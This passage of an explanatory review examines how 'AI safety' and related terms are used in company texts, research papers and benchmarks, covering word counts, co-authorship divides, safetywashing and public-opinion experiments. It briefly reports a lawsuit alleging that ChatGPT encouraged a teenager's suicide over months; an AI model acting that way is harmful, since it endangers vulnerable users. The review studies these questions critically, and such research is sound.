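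Trump did not coin the term, which Croxton (2026) describes in *'Super Intelligence'* as an existing term of art. Researchers normally use it for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses humans. By 30 September NIST had changed the title of its general page on AI to *Super intelligence*. Giella found both the old and new terms on the State Department's page about one of its AI projects, and California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term.

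The new usage could cause trouble for legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence, and under the executive branch's definition his ban would also cover parcel tracking, which he presumably does not intend. Representative Ted Lieu of California expects Congress to keep using "artificial intelligence" and to reserve "SI" for models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it.

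## What studies of company texts and research papers show

The renamed institutes are only a few cases, but researchers have also looked for patterns in larger collections of company documents and research papers. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the body of large-scale research on how people talk about AI as still relatively small. If vocabulary directs attention, people's words and the subjects they work on should at least change together.

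### What companies write about safety

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 public documents, 25 each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "safety", "harm", "trust" and "responsibility", and took the top results. They then used critical discourse analysis to code what the companies discussed and how.

The companies described safety as a responsibility they share with users, governments and civil society. They were much vaguer about accountability, meaning who has to answer for harm that has already happened. Google, for example, advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, because the wrong rules might "place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". The companies publicised their own committees and policies, and they welcomed regulation selectively. Anthropic wanted regulation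 to be "as surgical as possible".

The companies listed risks ranging from bias to bioweapons. They presented safety as a continuous cycle of testing, monitoring and correction. They also stressed that nobody can predict everything an AI system will do, which De and colleagues think gives the companies leeway for failures. Many of their metaphors came from dangerous industries. Anthropic, for example, compared tests of AI models to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests of new aircraft. De and colleagues argue that such comparisons legitimise the companies' authority. The comparisons could just as easily undermine that authority, since outside regulators can ground an aircraft or close a power station.

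De and colleagues started from the view that public language is a way of exercising power, and they defined safety to include equitable access, transparency and accountability. This affected how they read ambiguous passages. Google had written that it would be "undemocratic" to leave some contentious uses of AI to companies. They read this as strengthening Google's authority over all other uses, because it made the contentious ones look exceptional. On that reading, a company gains power whether it resists or accepts outside control, so it is hard to imagine a document that would have counted against their view. They acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and do not generalise. Still, a reader can see without a theory of power that a company has promised responsibility without specifying who would pay for any damage.

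Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted uses of "ethics" and related words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 articles (3.8%) contained any of these words, and 11 of those contained just one instance. The article that used them most announced the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title had included "ethics".

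| Word in OpenAI's web articles | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 |
| Trustworthy | 5 | 3 | 32 | 51 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

These are raw counts, so they partly reflect how much OpenAI wrote each year. Comparing two words within the same year avoids this problem. In 2022 OpenAI used "alignment" almost as often as "safe" and "safety", but by 2024 it used "safe" and "safety" about 17 times as often as "alignment".

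Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a language of safety and alignment, which they call ethics-washing. Their figures show that OpenAI rarely used the word "ethics", but not that "safety" replaced it, because OpenAI had hardly used that word earlier either, and not once on its website before 2019. A company can also work on bias without calling it ethics. Wilfley and colleagues did not examine staffing, spending or tests, and recommend that future researchers compare companies' statements with their practices.

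Their data show how word counts can mislead. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, more than in any other year, because OpenAI then mostly used it for the rule a program uses to choose its actions. By 2023 it often meant usage policies and regulation. Someone who looked only at the totals would have dated OpenAI's interest in regulation about six years too early.

OpenAI also used different words for different readers. "Ethics" or a related word appeared in 31 of its 180 research publications (17.2%), and two of the three publications that used these words most had outside co-authors.

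### What researchers study

Research papers are better evidence of where attention goes than companies' public language, because a paper takes months of work while a company can change its wording quickly. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keyword lists to sort them into 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 that matched both lists. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author collaborations were between people in the same group.

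Several of the disputed terms were themselves keywords. "Red teaming", "guardrails" and "AI alignment research" counted towards safety, and "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" towards ethics. A researcher who tested a chatbot for racism could therefore move a paper towards the safety side by calling the test red-teaming. Roytburg and Miller show that people who use the same words write together more often than chance would predict. But something other than vocabulary may keep the groups apart, since separate conferences, funders and university departments could have divided people first and then given each group its vocabulary.

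The separation is also less complete than the main figure suggests. Just over half of the researchers with at least two papers (2,328 of 4,564) had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also found that chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random. But these chains connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected in this way to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

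Computational linguists use "alignment" for both kinds of work. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 on sociotechnical alignment, which means making AI systems behave in socially desirable ways. They started with 37,260 abstracts, filtered them by keyword and topic, and had people read the remaining 790. Software then grouped the final set by the wording of the abstracts.

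| What the papers treat alignment as | Papers |
|---|---|
| Satisfying people's preferences | 75 |
| Matching values, moral judgements or cultural norms | 66 |
| Reducing bias and unfairness | 45 |
| Safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests | 32 |
| Adapting to individual users | 25 |
| Working across languages | 21 |
| Being accurate and consistent in conversation | 17 |

By this count, more papers treated alignment as a matter of bias than as a set of safety constraints. When human readers labelled the same papers by their aims, safety was the most common identifiable aim. The most common label overall was "underspecified", for abstracts that did not make clear what behaviour the researchers wanted. Dönmez and Falenska observe that the availability of data on preferences shaped the largest group. Their search terms, which included "preferences" and "feedback", would also have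 favoured it. The totals cover the whole period, so they cannot show whether the meaning of "alignment" changed before the research did.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, tracked subjects year by year from 2022 to 2025 by searching the technical documents for seven companies' models and the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Papers on AI safety increased from about 600 in 2022 (9% of all papers) to more than 2,000 in 2025 (12%). The most common subjects were false information and discrimination. Company documents covered discrimination from the start, and in 2024 and 2025 they gave more attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

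Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten on threats to people's thinking or mental health. Across the conferences, they found two papers on addiction to AI and none on deskilling, which means losing a skill by leaving the work to a machine. Both were worth studying. In one medical study they cite, doctors became worse at colonoscopies after working regularly with AI assistance.

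A keyword search can miss papers that describe the same harm differently, for example as over-reliance. But even if this search missed nine out of ten relevant papers, there would be only about 100 among the 18,000. Doctors and psychologists also mostly publish elsewhere. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a four-week study of emotional dependence among nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, which MIT researchers carried out with OpenAI. OpenAI was therefore studying the subject, even though the documents describing its models said little about it.

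Fearnley and Habli found that people were extending "safety" to loneliness, dependence on chatbots and compulsive use, but by 2025 the leading AI conferences had barely covered these subjects.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Researchers often choose problems that have a benchmark because it lets them demonstrate progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether improvements on safety benchmarks reflected anything beyond better models. "Safetywashing" means presenting work that mainly improves capability, or a company's reputation, as progress on safety. Their method had three steps:

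1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put all the tests on a common scale.
2. They combined the 12 results into one capability score per model. A technique called principal component analysis chose the weights so that the combined score captured as much as possible of the difference between models, which was about 71% of it.
3. They compared the models' order by capability with their order on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. A result of 100% means that the two orders are identical, and 0% that they are unrelated. A negative result means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

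In symbols, if z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's scores on the common scale and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, then:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Ren and colleagues examined two popular measures of alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, the correlation was 62.1%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the two alignment measures behaved much like additional capability tests. Both mostly tracked what Jha and colleagues call task reliability. In *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, Ren's team reports that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated highly with capability.

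These results show that a company could pass off a larger model as a safety advance, but not that any company did. A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. If larger models make fewer dangerous mistakes, their users are safer, even if nobody did separate safety research. Newer models have often had more safety training as well as more computation, so capability and safety scores could rise together even when a safety benchmark measures something distinct from capability.

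The models in that study, such as Llama 3, are now far behind the best. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four newer benchmarks for AI agents, run on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. Models' R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a standard knowledge test when recognising unsafe and harmless records counted equally, but 0.16 when only the harmless records counted. The answer to Ren and colleagues' question can therefore depend on how researchers score the test.

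A program that answered "unsafe" every time would get an official R-Judge score of 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

Models' safety rankings also differed between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. Wang and colleagues had seen an apparent trade-off between these two measures with seven models, a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 the correlation was 0.02. They ran each model only once per benchmark and treat all their analyses as exploratory.

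### Other explanations for the patterns

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could explain much of the change in language. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that the release brought more interest and investment, which led to more concern about existential risk. "Safe" and "safety" became six times as common in OpenAI's texts between 2022 and 2023, which fits this account. Whatever term it uses, a company with millions of new users has more to write about safety.

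New capabilities and new rules could explain the growing attention to weapons and cyberattacks just as well as a change in vocabulary could. Models became better at biology and hacking in the same years that governments started asking companies about those dangers, so the timing is not enough to tell the three explanations apart.

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose five reasons for the neglect of deskilling and addiction: companies focus on what the law requires and on what makes money, some harms are easier to identify, some are easier to make progress on, and academics follow the industry's lead. They say the list is based largely on their own perception. Difficulty of measurement fits the neglect of both harms well. A tester can spot abusive language in a single answer, but deskilling appears only after months, and in the person rather than the text. However, false information was among the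 most studied subjects even though it is also hard to check. The commercial motive explains this better, because customers will not rely on an assistant that makes things up.

De and colleagues cite a 2025 lawsuit alleging that a teenager killed himself after months of encouragement from ChatGPT. If the risk of lawsuits directs research, papers on emotional dependence should become more common after such cases, even if nobody changes the definition of "safety". The influence of funding is harder to assess. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that companies' money, computers and salaries draw academics towards the industry's questions, but they did not compare researchers with and without such support.

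Vocabulary still plays a part in some of these explanations. For example, a company that studies whatever the law requires will study the harms covered by the law's definitions.

### Experiments that change the message

An experiment can separate a message's effect from these other causes by showing different versions to similar people. Three experiments with members of the public have come close to doing this, but none used terms such as "AI safety" or "guardrails".

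*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still worried them more. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" draw attention away from present problems.

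This result is good evidence against the idea that an individual has a fixed supply of worry. Institutions are different because they can spend a grant or an inspector's time only once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health, raise public concern more effectively than extinction does. Some of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have a practical interest in which message works. Like Hoes and Gilardi, the team varied both the danger described and the wording.

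*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is the most direct test of wording. It examined anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were people. Participants read about language models or recommendation systems, then answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether humans risk losing control and whether safety testing works. Another group read an explicit warning about AI's dangers, to check whether opinions could change at all within one session. Any immediate effects of the anthropomorphic wording were modest. The experiment did not measure the effect of hearing the same words at work for years.
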